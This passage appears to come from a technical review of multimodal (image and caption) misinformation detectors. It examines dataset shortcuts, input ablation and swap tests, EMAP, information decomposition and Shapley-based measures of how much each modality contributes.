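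This problem appeared years earlier in research on image captioning. Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018), in *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, studied a dataset in which some captions have one word replaced by a similar but incorrect one. Their simple model did well even without image information, which they took as a sign of strong linguistic bias in the data.

### AI-generated images only among the false items

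Huang, Dugan and colleagues (2024) took the true pairs in *MiRAGeNews* from New York Times photographs and captions, with some from the BBC and CNN in the test set. To make the false pairs, they had GPT-4 turn true captions into misleading ones, then had an image generator, usually Midjourney, illustrate them. Because both the image and the caption in a false pair are machine-made, a detector can label the pair correctly by recognizing either one as machine-made.

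Their detector takes advantage of this. It runs an image detector and a caption detector separately and combines the two outputs without further training, so it never compares the picture with the caption. It scores above 98% F1 on pairs like those it was trained on, and 85% on pairs from new publishers and image generators. The second score may be too high, because GPT-4 wrote the false captions in the same way for both tests.

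Huang and colleagues set out to detect AI-generated news, and their design suits that purpose. Using their dataset as a benchmark for misinformation in general, as Sharma and Patil did, is a problem because the detector looks for traces of AI generation. It would miss a real photograph with a false caption and flag an honest illustration made with AI.

In *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) assembled Weibo26, a dataset of 15,154 Chinese items. It avoids tying AI generation to falsehood by including AI-generated images and AI-written text under both labels. For example, they used image generators to illustrate both true and false reports. They kept an item only when three reviewers approved it.

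Under this scheme, a generated image of a real event counts as true if it fits the report. Many newspaper editors would disagree with that label, but it means that looking generated no longer automatically marks an item as false. Style may still give away the label among items without generated content, because the false ones are debunked rumors and the true ones are verified news.

### Copies in the training and test data

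If the same item appears in the training and test data, a model that has memorized it can label it correctly. Verma found that 19.4% of the test articles in ISOT also appeared word for word in the training data. Removing duplicates lowered F1 by only 0.7 points, probably because the articles were already easy to classify. The drop could be larger on a harder dataset.

One label can also have more duplicates than the other. *Mining Dual Emotion for Fake News Detection* (2019) reports that removing duplicates from Weibo-16, a collection of posts with their comments, reduced the false items from 2,312 to 1,355. The true items had no duplicates, so having seen a post before was evidence that it was false.

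Repeated images create the same risk even when the text is new. *Multimodal Emergent Fake News Detection via Meta Neural Process Networks* randomly splits the posts about each event into one set for adapting the model and another for scoring it. Its Twitter data has about 25 posts per image, so the same picture must often have landed in both sets. *Exploiting Multi-domain Visual Information for Fake News Detection* splits its Weibo data more carefully, first grouping similar posts into 200 clusters so that no event appears on both sides of the split.

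Khatiwada searched NepOOC-M for near-identical images and found one photograph, in two sizes, that was in both the training and validation data. This kind of search can't match different photographs of the same event.

### A leak in the match between image and caption

Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues also calculated CLIP similarity, a measure of how well an image and a text match, for six datasets. In Fakeddit, true pairs scored about five points higher than false ones on average, while in CovID I and CovID II, two collections about COVID-19, the false pairs scored higher. Single-modality baselines would miss these differences.

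A detector trained on either COVID-19 dataset could learn to treat a close match between image and caption as a sign of falsehood. It would need both inputs to do this and might well beat the caption-only and image-only baselines, but it would also be more likely to flag a true post whose image shows exactly what the caption describes.

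## What happens when one input is removed, blanked or swapped

To find out which input a multimodal detector uses, researchers change either the image or the caption and check how far the detector's accuracy falls, or how many of its predictions change.

### Ways to change an input

The simplest method is to remove the image and give the detector only the caption. Many detectors can't run with an input missing, because the classifier expects a vector of fixed length, so researchers often blank the input instead. They replace the image with a white one, or the caption with padding tokens (the filler added when a text is shorter than a language model's maximum length). *MM-FusionNet*, a 2025 paper on a detector of that name, uses a vector of zeros or a learned "null" vector.

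Another option is to give each item the image or caption of a different item. *Perceptual Score* (2021) defines a version of this test. For each test item i with image I, caption C and label y, draw another item j at random from the test set and calculate

accuracy after the swap = share of items for which f(I_j, C_i) = y_i.

One advantage is that there is nothing to tune, whereas blanking requires someone to choose what an empty picture looks like.

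However, swapping the image can change the correct label. A true pair usually becomes false when a random photograph replaces its image, while a false pair usually stays false. If half the test items are true, a detector that compares image and caption perfectly will correctly label almost every swapped pair false, but score only about 50% against the original labels. A detector that uses only the caption scores the same as before the swap. A large drop in this test is therefore a sign that the detector uses the image. Counting changed predictions, as Khatiwada did on NepOOC-M, gives the same information without labels.

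Removing an input can also change the correct answer, because each half of an out-of-context pair is genuine on its own. *Decoupling and Regulating Modality Heads for Fake News Detection under Missing Modality* examines 295 such items from the news dataset FineFake. A vision-language model fine-tuned on complete items labeled only 25% of the photographs and 21% of the texts real when it received them alone. If a removal test kept the original label, "fake", the same answers would count as 75% and 79% accurate. Keeping the original label makes sense for testing whether the output changes, but the resulting score is a poor measure of how well the model judges a photograph on its own.

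### Testing a trained detector or training a new one

Changing an input to a trained detector shows how much that detector relies on it, while training a new detector without that input shows how well the remaining input predicts the dataset's labels. On Fakeddit, for example, the image and the caption each predict about 90% of the labels, but a detector trained on both might have learned to use only the caption. Blanking the caption would then reduce that detector to guessing, even though a new detector trained on images alone would reach about 90% accuracy.

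When a trained detector's inputs are changed, its accuracy may fall because it has lost useful information or because it was never trained on blank inputs. *BASED-XAI* (2022) describes this problem by quoting earlier work by Hooker and colleagues. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, add that a network's random starting weights can affect its output on inputs unlike its training data. They also found that some substitutes for the removed input are less like the training data than others. Retraining avoids the problem, but it produces a different detector from the one under study.

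On FineFake, four detectors scored between 78% and 80% on complete items. When they received only the images, all four labeled every fake image fake, but also at least 98.9% of the genuine ones. Their output was almost constant, so it is weak evidence of how much the images mattered when the text was present.

### When the image and the caption agree

A detector may use an input even when blanking it causes little or no drop in accuracy. Suppose a detector gives a false item a score of +3 for its image and +3 for its caption, and labels an item false when the total is above zero. Blanking either input lowers the total from +6 to +3, so the label stays the same and accuracy doesn't drop, although the detector gives the two inputs equal weight.

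Replacing the image can reveal what blanking misses. If the new image comes from a true item and scores −3, it cancels out the caption's score. But a random replacement comes from an item with the opposite label only half the time when the labels are equally common, and only 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) on GossipCop, where about 80% of the items are real. The test is therefore weaker on GossipCop.

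*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) calls the two kinds of test "deletion" and "contradiction", and argues that relying on accuracy has led to inconsistent findings across studies. Research on misinformation shows this inconsistency.

### Five detectors that rely on text

In *Enhancing Multimodal Misinformation Detection by Replaying the Whole Story*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five detectors on GossipCop, Weibo and Twitter. Two join a standard image encoder to a standard text encoder (ResNet with BERT, and MAE with DeBERTaV3), one uses CLIP, and two, CAFE and BMR, were designed to detect misinformation. The researchers compared each full detector with four variants. Two variants had a blanked input (a white image, or padding tokens for text), and two had the image or text swapped for another item's.

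The detectors always did best with both inputs intact. Blanking or replacing the image made little difference in most cases, while blanking or replacing the text reduced accuracy much more and left some detectors nearly useless. The paper shows the gaps in a chart but doesn't give the numbers.

The size of a gap also depends on how far the detector scores above always guessing the most common label. The ResNet and BERT detector scores 87.2% on GossipCop, but labeling every item real would score 79.9%, so the two inputs together add only about seven points. On Weibo, where the labels are almost evenly split, they add about 40 points.

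Wang and colleagues say that the full variant trains on the original pairs, but not how they produced the other variants, so it is not entirely clear whether they retrained the detectors. They report that BMR without text tended to label every Twitter post real, with high confidence, which suggests that they changed the inputs of detectors they had already trained. Since 57% of those posts are false, a detector retrained on images that found nothing useful in them would more likely have learned to label them all false.

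If so, the replacement results on Weibo are fairly good evidence that these detectors made little use of the images. About half of the replacement images would have come from items with the opposite label, so if the detectors had relied on the images, many predictions should have changed.

Other detectors have reacted more strongly. *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?* reports that detectors trained on the original image-text pairs performed significantly worse when the researchers shuffled the images among the test tweets. When the researchers made small changes designed to cause errors, accuracy dropped by more than 30% for changes to the images and by less than 10% for changes to the text. Those detectors clearly responded to images, but sensitivity to a deliberate attack does not show that they relied on images in ordinary posts.

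### Measuring contribution by confidence

Wang and colleagues also propose a "contribution degree", based on entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is zero when the detector gives one label a probability of 100%, and highest when it gives both labels 50%:

H(y | I, C) = −Σ p(y | I, C) log p(y | I, C)

The image's contribution is the amount by which it reduces this uncertainty:

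G(image) = H(y | blank image, C) − H(y | I, C)

The text's contribution is calculated the same way, with the text blanked instead. If the detector gives "false" a probability of 90% without the image and 95% with it, the entropy falls from about 0.33 to 0.20 (using natural logarithms), so the image contributes about 0.13. By this measure, text contributed more than images, and some images made a negative contribution.

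The formula doesn't account for which label the detector chooses. If the probability of "false" is 5% without the image and 95% with it, the entropy is the same both times, so the image's contribution is zero even though it reversed the verdict. It also doesn't account for whether the verdict is correct, so an image that makes the detector more confident in a wrong answer counts as a positive contribution.

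The negative values are also a warning sign. True information gain cannot be negative on average, because learning more cannot increase average uncertainty about the label. The measured gain can be negative here because a detector's confidence on a white image is not the same as its uncertainty when the image is unknown.

The researchers attribute the imbalance to the images, which they think usually show only part of the story in the text. Their remedy, RETSIMD, divides the text into five segments and uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to illustrate each one. A graph neural network, which processes items together with the links between them, then combines these pictures with the original. Extra training objectives encourage each picture to match its segment and to help predict the label. Adding RETSIMD to BMR raised accuracy from 87.3% to 88.4% on GossipCop, from 90.9% to 92.0% on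 Weibo and from 66.7% to 69.6% on Twitter.

These gains do not show that the detector makes better use of the original photograph. The new pictures come from the text, so they mostly give the detector the same information in another form, and training them to predict the label could add new shortcuts. The paper says that RETSIMD increases the image's contribution, but its results table shows a lower value in all 18 comparisons, which under the formula means the image contributes less. For the ResNet and BERT detector on Weibo, the value falls from 0.076 to 0.063.

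### 675 detectors that rely more on images

Sharma and Patil reached the opposite conclusion. They combined five image encoders, five text encoders, three ways of fusing the inputs and three classifiers, which gives 225 detectors for each of three datasets. They then removed one input at test time, without retraining the detectors.

Their main metric is macro-precision, the average of the classes' precision scores. They also report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false item a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing. The table shows the average drop in percentage points.

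| Dataset | Macro-precision, no image | Macro-precision, no text | AUROC, no image | AUROC, no text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 9.6 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 6.4 |
| MiRAGeNews | 21.7 | 6.5 | 17.1 | 3.3 |
| VLDBench | 9.0 | 1.4 | 8.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 13.4 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 3.9 |

Removing the image hurt performance more than removing the text on every dataset, and in 76% of the individual comparisons of macro-precision. The paper reports extremely small p-values for the difference, but the 675 detectors share three datasets and ten encoders, so the p-values are evidence that the result holds across many designs but not that it would hold on other datasets.

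Some of the drops in macro-precision are partly a side effect of the missing input. Two of the fusion methods combine the outputs of separate image and caption classifiers, one using raw scores and the other using probabilities. With logistic regression on MiRAGeNews, removing the image lowered macro-precision by 13.1 points with raw scores and 43.6 points with probabilities. AUROC without the image was 87.3% for both methods, so the captions ranked the items equally well. The missing probabilities must have shifted the scores relative to the cutoff between "true" and "false". The paper does not specify what it substitutes for a missing input.

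AUROC is a better measure here because it doesn't depend on the cutoff. Removing the image still lowers it about three times as much as removing the text. The shifted cutoff exaggerates some of the drops but cannot explain why images matter more overall.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies have no datasets in common, and their detectors differ in several ways. Removing the image lowers performance sharply on MiRAGeNews, probably because a detector can identify the false items there by their AI-generated images. Even with MiRAGeNews excluded, performance drops more on average without the image (9.3 points) than without the text (4.0 points).

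Sharma and Patil also cut all texts at 64 tokens. VLDBench pairs images with news articles, so for many items the detector probably received little more than the opening lines. This may be why removing the text lowered performance by only 1.4 points. Wang and colleagues allowed 128 tokens, which is still much shorter than a typical GossipCop article, but their detectors still relied mainly on text. Rerunning the VLDBench experiment with longer texts would show how much the limit matters.

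Another difference is that Sharma and Patil kept all their encoders frozen, while Wang and colleagues trained their BERT-type text encoders further on each dataset. That training could help an encoder learn the writing styles of true and false posts. But text can also predict better than images when the encoders are frozen. *Interpreting Multimodal Fake News Detection Models* (Saad Eldien, Gomaa and colleagues, 2026) used frozen encoders on a fifth of Fakeddit, with six classes instead of two. Its text-only model had a macro-F1 of 77.5%, compared with 70.0% for the image-only model and 85.4% for the model that used both.

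The datasets are probably the main reason for the disagreement. Using the same CLIP encoder and nearly the same detector, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the image alone did best on VMU-Twitter and the caption alone did best on COSMOS. Two teams working on different benchmarks could easily get opposite results for the same reason.

### Why Twitter favors images in one study and text in another

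Different datasets cannot fully explain the Twitter results, because Papadopoulos and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used versions of the same collection.

| | Papadopoulos and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 17,530 | 13,924 |
| Images | 514 | 514 |
| Image encoder | CLIP | ResNet, MAE or CLIP |
| Test of one input | New detectors trained on one input | Detectors trained on both, with one input blanked or replaced |
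| Accuracy with both inputs | 79.7% to 80.5% | 66.0% to 66.7%, for those using ResNet and BERT |

Both results could be right, because the tests measure different things. Images may predict the label well on their own even if the detectors in the later study learned to rely on text. By Wang and colleagues' measure, the image contributed more to the ResNet and BERT detector on Twitter (0.143) than on Weibo (0.076) or GossipCop (0.035). The measure has serious flaws, but this ordering fits the earlier finding that Twitter images are unusually informative.

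How the researchers split the data may matter too. Papadopoulos and colleagues used the official split, in which no test image appears in the training data. *Harmfully Manipulated Images Matter in Multimodal Misinformation Detection* (2024), an earlier paper by Wang's group, used the same 13,924 tweets and put 70% in training, 10% in validation and 20% in testing. The group's later paper probably did the same. Neither paper specifies whether tweets that share an image were put in the same subset.

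If the tweets were split at random, most of the test images would also have appeared in training. That should have made images more useful, at least if tweets with the same image usually have the same label. It should also have raised accuracy, but the ResNet and BERT detectors scored only about ten points higher than labeling every tweet false would have. Random splitting therefore seems unlikely to explain the reliance on text.

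A fair comparison would use one data split for both tests. Researchers could train image-only and text-only detectors on it, then blank and swap the inputs of a detector trained on images and text together.

### One image with three captions

Papadopoulos and colleagues ran a small swap test on VMU-Twitter. They took a detector trained on both inputs and gave it one image with its own caption, then with the captions of two other tweets. It labeled all three pairs "true". They conclude that the detector does not use the caption.

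That conclusion is too strong for a test of one image. The captions may have changed the detector's score without moving it past the cutoff. The dataset also wasn't built by mismatching images and captions, so a detector trained on it is unlikely to learn to treat a mismatch as a sign of falsehood.

In a similar demonstration on COSMOS, Papadopoulos and colleagues gave a detector trained on CHASMA-D two false image-caption pairs that were nearly identical except for a slight difference in caption wording. The detector labeled one true and the other false, although the difference did not affect whether the claim was true.

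Both examples illustrate the behavior but cannot show how often it occurs. A simple check for VMU-Twitter would be to swap the captions of all 1,090 test tweets and report how many predicted labels change and how far the scores move.

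## Measuring how much of a prediction depends on the image, the caption or their combination

Removing or swapping an input can show whether a detector uses it, but not whether the detector compares the image with the caption. A detector can use both and still evaluate each one separately.

### How adding two scores can beat both baselines

A detector that uses both the image and the caption can beat the image-only and caption-only baselines without relating the two. Suppose it adds a score for the image to a score for the caption, then labels an item true if the total is above zero and fake otherwise. A doctored photograph with an ordinary caption might score −3 for the image and +1 for the caption, while a genuine photograph with an absurd caption might score +1 for the image and −3 for the caption. Both totals are −2, so the detector labels both items fake. With the same scores, an image-only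 detector would catch only the doctored photograph, and a caption-only detector would catch only the absurd caption.

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model of this kind "multimodally additive". Its output has the form

f(I, C) = g(I) + h(C),

where g and h can be as complicated as we like. Two large neural networks, one for images and one for captions, still form an additive model if their scores are simply added. Logistic regression on concatenated vectors is the standard example.

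Logistic regression and XGBoost, which can represent interactions, were the two best classifiers in Sharma and Patil's large comparison of detector designs. They tied when results were averaged over three ways of combining the inputs, but differed on concatenated vectors. There, XGBoost had higher macro-precision on MMFakeBench (76.2% to 72.2%) and VLDBench (65.0% to 62.9%), while logistic regression was ahead on MiRAGeNews (91.6% to 89.8%).

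XGBoost's leads might come from interactions between image and caption, or from more complicated patterns that it finds within the image vector or the caption vector alone. Comparing two models can't separate these explanations, so Hessel and Lee devised a test that needs only one model.

### EMAP: taking the interaction out of a trained detector

The test is called EMAP, for empirical multimodally-additive function projection. It replaces a detector's scores with those of the closest additive model and checks whether accuracy falls. For a test set of N items, we run the detector on every image with every caption, N² pairs in all. The new score for item i is then

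the average score of image i over all captions
+ the average score of caption i over all images
− the average score over all N² pairs.

The last term subtracts the overall average because both of the other terms include it. Hessel and Lee prove that, of all additive models, this one has the lowest squared error relative to the original scores over the N² pairs. The method has no settings to tune.

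In the four-cell example with the flood and the protest, a detector that compares image and caption might give matched pairs +1 and mismatched pairs −1:

| | Flood caption | Protest caption | Image average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood photograph | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Protest photograph | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Caption average | 0 | 0 | 0 (overall) |

Every projected score is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. The detector classified all four pairs correctly before the projection, but does no better than chance after it.

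EMAP can also distinguish two detectors that had identical scores earlier. In the altered example, where only the true captions end in a full stop, suppose the punctuation detector gives +1 to captions that have one and −1 to the rest. Each photograph's average over the four captions is then 0, and each caption's average is its own score, so the projection leaves this detector's scores unchanged. The comparing detector's scores still drop to 0 on every pair. EMAP therefore separates the two detectors without anyone having to discover the full stops or put them back.

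A realistic test set has many different photographs, so nearly all of the N² image-caption pairs are mismatched. A detector that compares image and caption perfectly would score almost all of them −1, so every projected score would be close to −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. The projected detector would label everything false and be right about half the time on a balanced test.

The projection can leave accuracy unchanged even when the scores contain some interaction. For example, a detector might give +1 only when the photograph looks unedited and the caption looks professional, and −1 otherwise. If the four combinations are equally common, the projected scores are 0.5 when both conditions hold, −0.5 when one does and −1.5 when neither does. The signs don't change, so the labels stay the same. This seems right, because the detector assesses the photograph and the caption separately and never checks whether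 they belong together.

A fall in accuracy is evidence that a detector combines the image and caption, but the way it combines them may itself be a shortcut. In the two COVID-19 collections where false pairs matched more closely than true ones, accuracy would also fall for a detector that treated a close match as suspicious.

### What EMAP found in 2020

Hessel and Lee first checked the method on tasks they knew required both inputs. In one, the label depended on whether the product of two hidden vectors, one in each modality, was positive. A neural network scored 99.0%, and its projection scored 53.8%. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images designed to prevent text-only answers, LXMERT, a Transformer pretrained on images and text, scored 70.3%, and its projection scored 40.5%. The projection still scored higher than the 23.4% that came from always giving the most common answer, so LXMERT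 also relied partly on separate cues from the question and the picture.

They then took seven tasks that nobody had balanced in this way, using posts from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit. On six of them, the projection barely changed the best interactive models' scores. On the remaining task, the weighted F1 (an average that counts larger classes more) fell from 53.4% to 51.0%. That task is to decide whether a tweet's picture shows what the text describes and whether the picture adds meaning. A loss of 2.4 points is surprisingly small for a task about how image and text relate.

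Hessel and Lee's results on classifying the sentiment of tweets are relevant to the comparison between XGBoost and logistic regression. An interactive model scored 80.9% and a linear one 76.1%, but the projection of the interactive model scored 80.7%. Nearly all of the interactive model's advantage therefore came from better use of each input on its own, rather than from interactions between them.

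These findings describe the models and datasets of 2020, and better encoders and larger training sets might well change them. Hessel and Lee suggest that the tasks may not need interactions, that models may need far more data to learn them, or that the encoders were too weak to supply the necessary details. They also warn that EMAP evaluates a particular model on particular data and cannot show what a task requires in general.

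Nobody appears to have published EMAP scores for misinformation detectors, though the test would answer several open questions with little compute. On Fakeddit, detectors that use one input score about 90% and detectors that use both score about 95%. EMAP would show whether the extra five points require any interaction between image and caption. VMU-Twitter's 1,090 test tweets share 104 images, so the projection would need at most 113,360 distinct pairs. Where the encoders are frozen, only the small classifier on top has to run on every pair.

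### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

EMAP describes a trained detector, whereas *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) measures how much the inputs in a dataset reveal about the label. It uses mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the inputs reduces uncertainty about the label. One bit is enough to determine which of two equally likely labels is correct.

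Their method, partial information decomposition, divides the total into four parts. Redundant information is available from either input. Some information is unique to the image, and some to the caption. Synergistic information is available only from the two together. The parts satisfy

information in image and caption together = redundant + unique to image + unique to caption + synergistic
information in the image alone = redundant + unique to image
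information in the caption alone = redundant + unique to caption.

Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so Liang and colleagues adopt an existing rule as well. They compare all possible datasets in which each input has the same statistical relationship to the label as in the real data, but images and captions may be paired differently. The dataset with the least total information about the label contains only what the inputs must supply separately. Any further information in the real data is synergistic.

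| Case | Redundant | Unique to image | Unique to caption | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Same pairs, with the full-stop cue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Image and caption each reveal the label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True only if image and caption both pass a check | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Liang and colleagues used the standard logical functions in the first and last rows to test their estimates, and the other two rows follow from the equations. Adding the full stop moves the whole bit from synergistic to unique, even though the pairs are still false for the same reason. The decomposition measures what a model needs to predict the label, which can differ from what makes an item true.

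The last row is the detector with the unedited photograph and the professional caption. EMAP doesn't change its accuracy, but the decomposition assigns half a bit to synergy. Knowing only that the photograph passed its check isn't enough to determine the label. Predicting the label requires both inputs, but adding a separate score for each is enough. A high synergy value therefore doesn't prove that a task requires comparing the image with the caption.

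Real photographs and captions have too many possible values for an exact calculation, so Liang and colleagues either sort them into a limited number of clusters or train neural networks to approximate the result. They tested both methods on artificial data containing about 0.56 bits of purely synergistic information. Both correctly identified synergy as the largest part, but the estimates were far too low, at 0.14 and 0.15 bits. They also included 0.07 and 0.11 bits of redundancy, when the data had none. In misinformation data, clustering captions by general content would probably also lose a cue as small as a final full stop.

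The study's datasets cover tasks such as sarcasm detection and medical prediction, not misinformation. Synergy made up 75% of the estimated information in VQA 2.0, which is consistent with how its creators balanced the dataset.

The same calculation works on a trained model if its predictions replace the true labels. Across ten kinds of model, synergy averaged 0.21 bits and redundancy 0.41. For an additive model, synergy was 0.09 bits. The results also help explain the removal tests. Models lost more performance without an input when they had more information unique to it (a correlation of 0.8). When a model had almost no such information, its loss was correlated with synergy (0.73) and almost unrelated to redundancy (0.01). We would expect this if the remaining input can make up for the missing one.

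### Why a split between image and caption leaves out the interaction

A more common way to describe a detector is to divide the credit for each prediction among its inputs. Sharma and Patil did this with SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its players. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added.

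On average, image features received 61.6% of the total attribution in Sharma and Patil's detectors. The share was 53.8% on MMFakeBench, 63.8% on VLDBench and 67.1% on MiRAGeNews. This fits their finding that removing the image reduced performance more than removing the text did.

The two shares always add up to 100%, so any interaction has to be divided between the two inputs. For a matched pair from the four-cell example, the comparing detector's average score is 0 when neither input or only one is known, and 1 when both are known. Whichever input comes second therefore gets the full point, and averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.5. An additive detector that gives 0.5 for the photograph and 0.5 for the caption would have the same Shapley values. The even split is correct for both detectors, but we can't tell from it which one compares the photograph with the caption.

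### Three ways to label single items

Benchmarks mix items that need both the image and the caption with items that don't, so a single number for a whole dataset is of limited use for cleaning it. Lin and colleagues tried to label each item automatically as image-biased, text-biased or "modality-balanced". They used Fakeddit and MMFakeBench, a collection of 11,000 pairs that includes AI-generated images and text.

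The procedure needs four trained models: an image-only detector (UnivFD), a text-only detector (FFNews), a detector that takes both inputs (HAMMER) and a vision-language model (MiniCPM-V 2.6). The researchers trained them on part of each dataset and analyzed the rest. Three measures each produce a label, and the procedure assigns the majority label. If all three disagree, it assigns the most common category.

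**Modality benefit** uses Shapley values, but it divides correctness instead of a score. Let V be the number of inputs a detector received if its answer was right, and 0 if it was wrong. The value of the image is

φ(image) = ½ [V(image) + V(both) − V(caption)],

and the value of the caption is

φ(caption) = ½ [V(caption) + V(both) − V(image)].

If the image-only detector and the detector with both inputs are right but the text-only detector is wrong, then V(image) = 1, V(caption) = 0 and V(both) = 2. The image gets ½(1 + 2 − 0) = 1.5 and the caption gets ½(0 + 2 − 1) = 0.5. The item counts as image-biased because the image has the larger value.

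The measure counts a lucky guess the same as any other correct answer. About 69% of the MMFakeBench items that Lin and colleagues used for validation are false, so a detector that labeled every image false would be right that often. UnivFD scored 74.3%, so many of the items on which the image appears to help may be false items that the detector labeled false by default.

**Modality flow** looks inside the vision-language model. Such a model divides its input into tokens, which are small pieces of the image or text, and its attention weights determine how much each position draws on the others. Lin and colleagues multiply each weight by the gradient of the loss, which indicates how much a small change in that weight would affect the prediction error:

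saliency = | Σ over attention heads of A × ∂L/∂A |.

They calculate this for the last attention layer, add up the values to the output from image tokens and from text tokens separately, and convert the two sums to shares. An item is balanced if the shares differ by less than 25 percentage points, which puts the image's share between 37.5% and 62.5%. One of the researchers chose this cutoff by labeling 20 items by hand.

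The choice to sum the values matters because an image usually has many more tokens than a caption. When Lin and colleagues averaged over tokens instead, the measure classified 99% of Fakeddit items and 100% of MMFakeBench items as text-biased. They rejected the average partly because these results seemed unreasonable. That may be sensible, but it means that the choice between summing and averaging largely determines the result. Using the last layer creates another problem. By then, a text position may already contain information that earlier layers copied from the image, so attention to text doesn't necessarily show that the model relies on the text.

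**Modality causal effect** divides each input further. MiniCPM picks out the main object in the image, and a language model, Llama 3, picks out the caption's keywords. The rest of the image and the remaining words count as irrelevant. The researchers then combine five outputs:

O = tanh(O_object) + tanh(O_background) + tanh(O_keywords) + tanh(O_other words) + O_pair.

The image-only and text-only detectors provide the first four, and the detector with both inputs provides the last. The tanh function compresses any number into the range from −1 to 1.

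The method compares O with what it would have been if part of the input had been blank. For the keywords, there is a direct effect and an effect through the combination:

direct effect = O(keywords present, pair output blank) − O(both blank)
effect through the combination = O(both present) − O(keywords present, pair output blank).

Lin and colleagues treat a direct effect as bias and an effect through the combination as balance, and they label each item by its largest effect. If the other terms stay fixed, the direct effect reduces to the change in tanh(O_keywords) when the keywords replace blank text, and the effect through the combination to the change in O_pair.

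That change doesn't require any interaction between the image and the caption. If HAMMER only added an image score to a caption score, or ignored the image, O_pair could still change a great deal when real inputs replaced blank ones, and the item would count as balanced. The formula also makes this outcome more likely, because tanh limits each direct effect to less than 2, while O_pair has no such limit.

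### How well the labels match human judgment

To check the results, three graduate students in computer science labeled 300 items from each dataset. They labeled 75% of the Fakeddit items balanced, 15% image-biased and 10% text-biased. For MMFakeBench, the figures were 74%, 13% and 13%. The table shows how often the automatic labels matched the students' labels. The first row shows the result of labeling every item balanced.

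| Method | Fakeddit | MMFakeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Always "balanced" | about 75% | 73.7% |
| Modality benefit | 71.7% | 48.7% |
| Modality flow | 65.7% | 50.3% |
| Modality causal effect | 64.7% | 68.3% |
| Vote | 79.3% | 83.3% |
| Vote, with a different image-only detector | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| Vote, with a different text-only detector | 74.7% | 63.0% |
| Vote, with a different two-input detector | 76.7% | 60.0% |

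Always answering "balanced" scores higher than any of the three measures alone. Combining the measures by vote beats that baseline by about 4 points on Fakeddit and 10 on MMFakeBench. The results in the table support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that combining the measures is essential.

However, the improvement depends on the choice of detectors. Replacing one detector changed agreement by up to 11 points on Fakeddit and 23 on MMFakeBench. Five of the six replacements left the vote no better than the constant answer. Lin and colleagues also tried three detectors for each role on Fakeddit, a setup they describe as more robust, but agreement was 73.3%, still slightly below the constant answer.

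The vote is least reliable on the biased items, which are the ones a dataset builder would want to remove. On MMFakeBench, it labelled 13 of the 300 items image-biased, and the annotators agreed on 9 of them. The annotators had found about 39 image-biased items, so the vote missed roughly three quarters of them.

A masking test supports the labels better. Lin and colleagues hid 60% of the image or the text and measured HAMMER's accuracy on the items that the vote had labeled biased. For text-biased items in MMFakeBench, hiding text lowered accuracy by 28.6 points, compared with 6.1 for hiding the image. For image-biased items in Fakeddit, hiding the image lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, compared with 1.8 for hiding text. For both kinds of item on both datasets, accuracy fell more when the hidden input was the one named in the label. The test is somewhat circular because HAMMER had helped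 to produce the labels. It also leaves out the balanced items, so it doesn't test whether they need both inputs.

### What "balanced" means

Subtracting one Shapley value from the other in the modality benefit measure gives

φ(image) − φ(caption) = V(image) − V(caption).

V(both) cancels out, so whether an item counts as balanced depends only on the two single-input detectors, not on whether the detector with both inputs was right.

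| Image alone | Caption alone | Both | φ(image) | φ(caption) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 1.5 | 0.5 | Image-biased |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 0.5 | 1.5 | Text-biased |
| Right | Right | Right | 1 | 1 | Balanced |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | Balanced |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | Balanced |

An item that can be classified from either the image or the caption alone gets the same values as an item that can be classified only from both together. In terms of the information decomposition, "balanced" covers both redundancy and synergy. Only synergistic items require comparing the image with the caption, so a "balanced" result doesn't show whether a benchmark requires that comparison.

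Most of the Fakeddit items that the measure classifies as balanced must be redundant. The text-only detector was right on 89.2% of the validation items, so the two single-input detectors were both wrong on at most 10.8%. The measure classified 85% of the 300 sampled posts as balanced. If the detectors were about as accurate on that sample, both were right on at least 74% of the posts.

Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis on MMFakeBench with large models in every role. These models scored 100% on the validation items from the image alone, from the text alone and from both, and the measure then labeled every sampled item balanced. Lin and colleagues call this a "saturation effect" that makes the measure meaningless. The measure also missed about the strongest sign of unimodal bias that a dataset could give, which is a perfect score from either input alone.

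The cancellation also implies that replacing the detector that takes both inputs should not change the measure's results. Agreement with the annotators stayed at 48.7% on MMFakeBench, but on Fakeddit it fell from 71.7% to 68.7%, which the published formula cannot explain.

The annotators used a different definition. They rated from 0 to 5 how sufficient the image was for a prediction, how sufficient the text was, and how far the two together allowed a prediction that neither would allow alone. The highest average rating determined the label. Their "balanced" label should therefore mean synergy, while the benefit measure mostly found redundancy on Fakeddit. Agreement between the annotators and the measure means little, because both put a large majority of items in a category called "balanced".

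Lin and colleagues modeled their ratings on those in the information decomposition paper, where Liang and colleagues also asked annotators to rate redundancy. Lin and colleagues left this question out, so their annotators had no obvious way to rate a post they could judge from either input alone. Some may have called it balanced, since neither input seemed more important.

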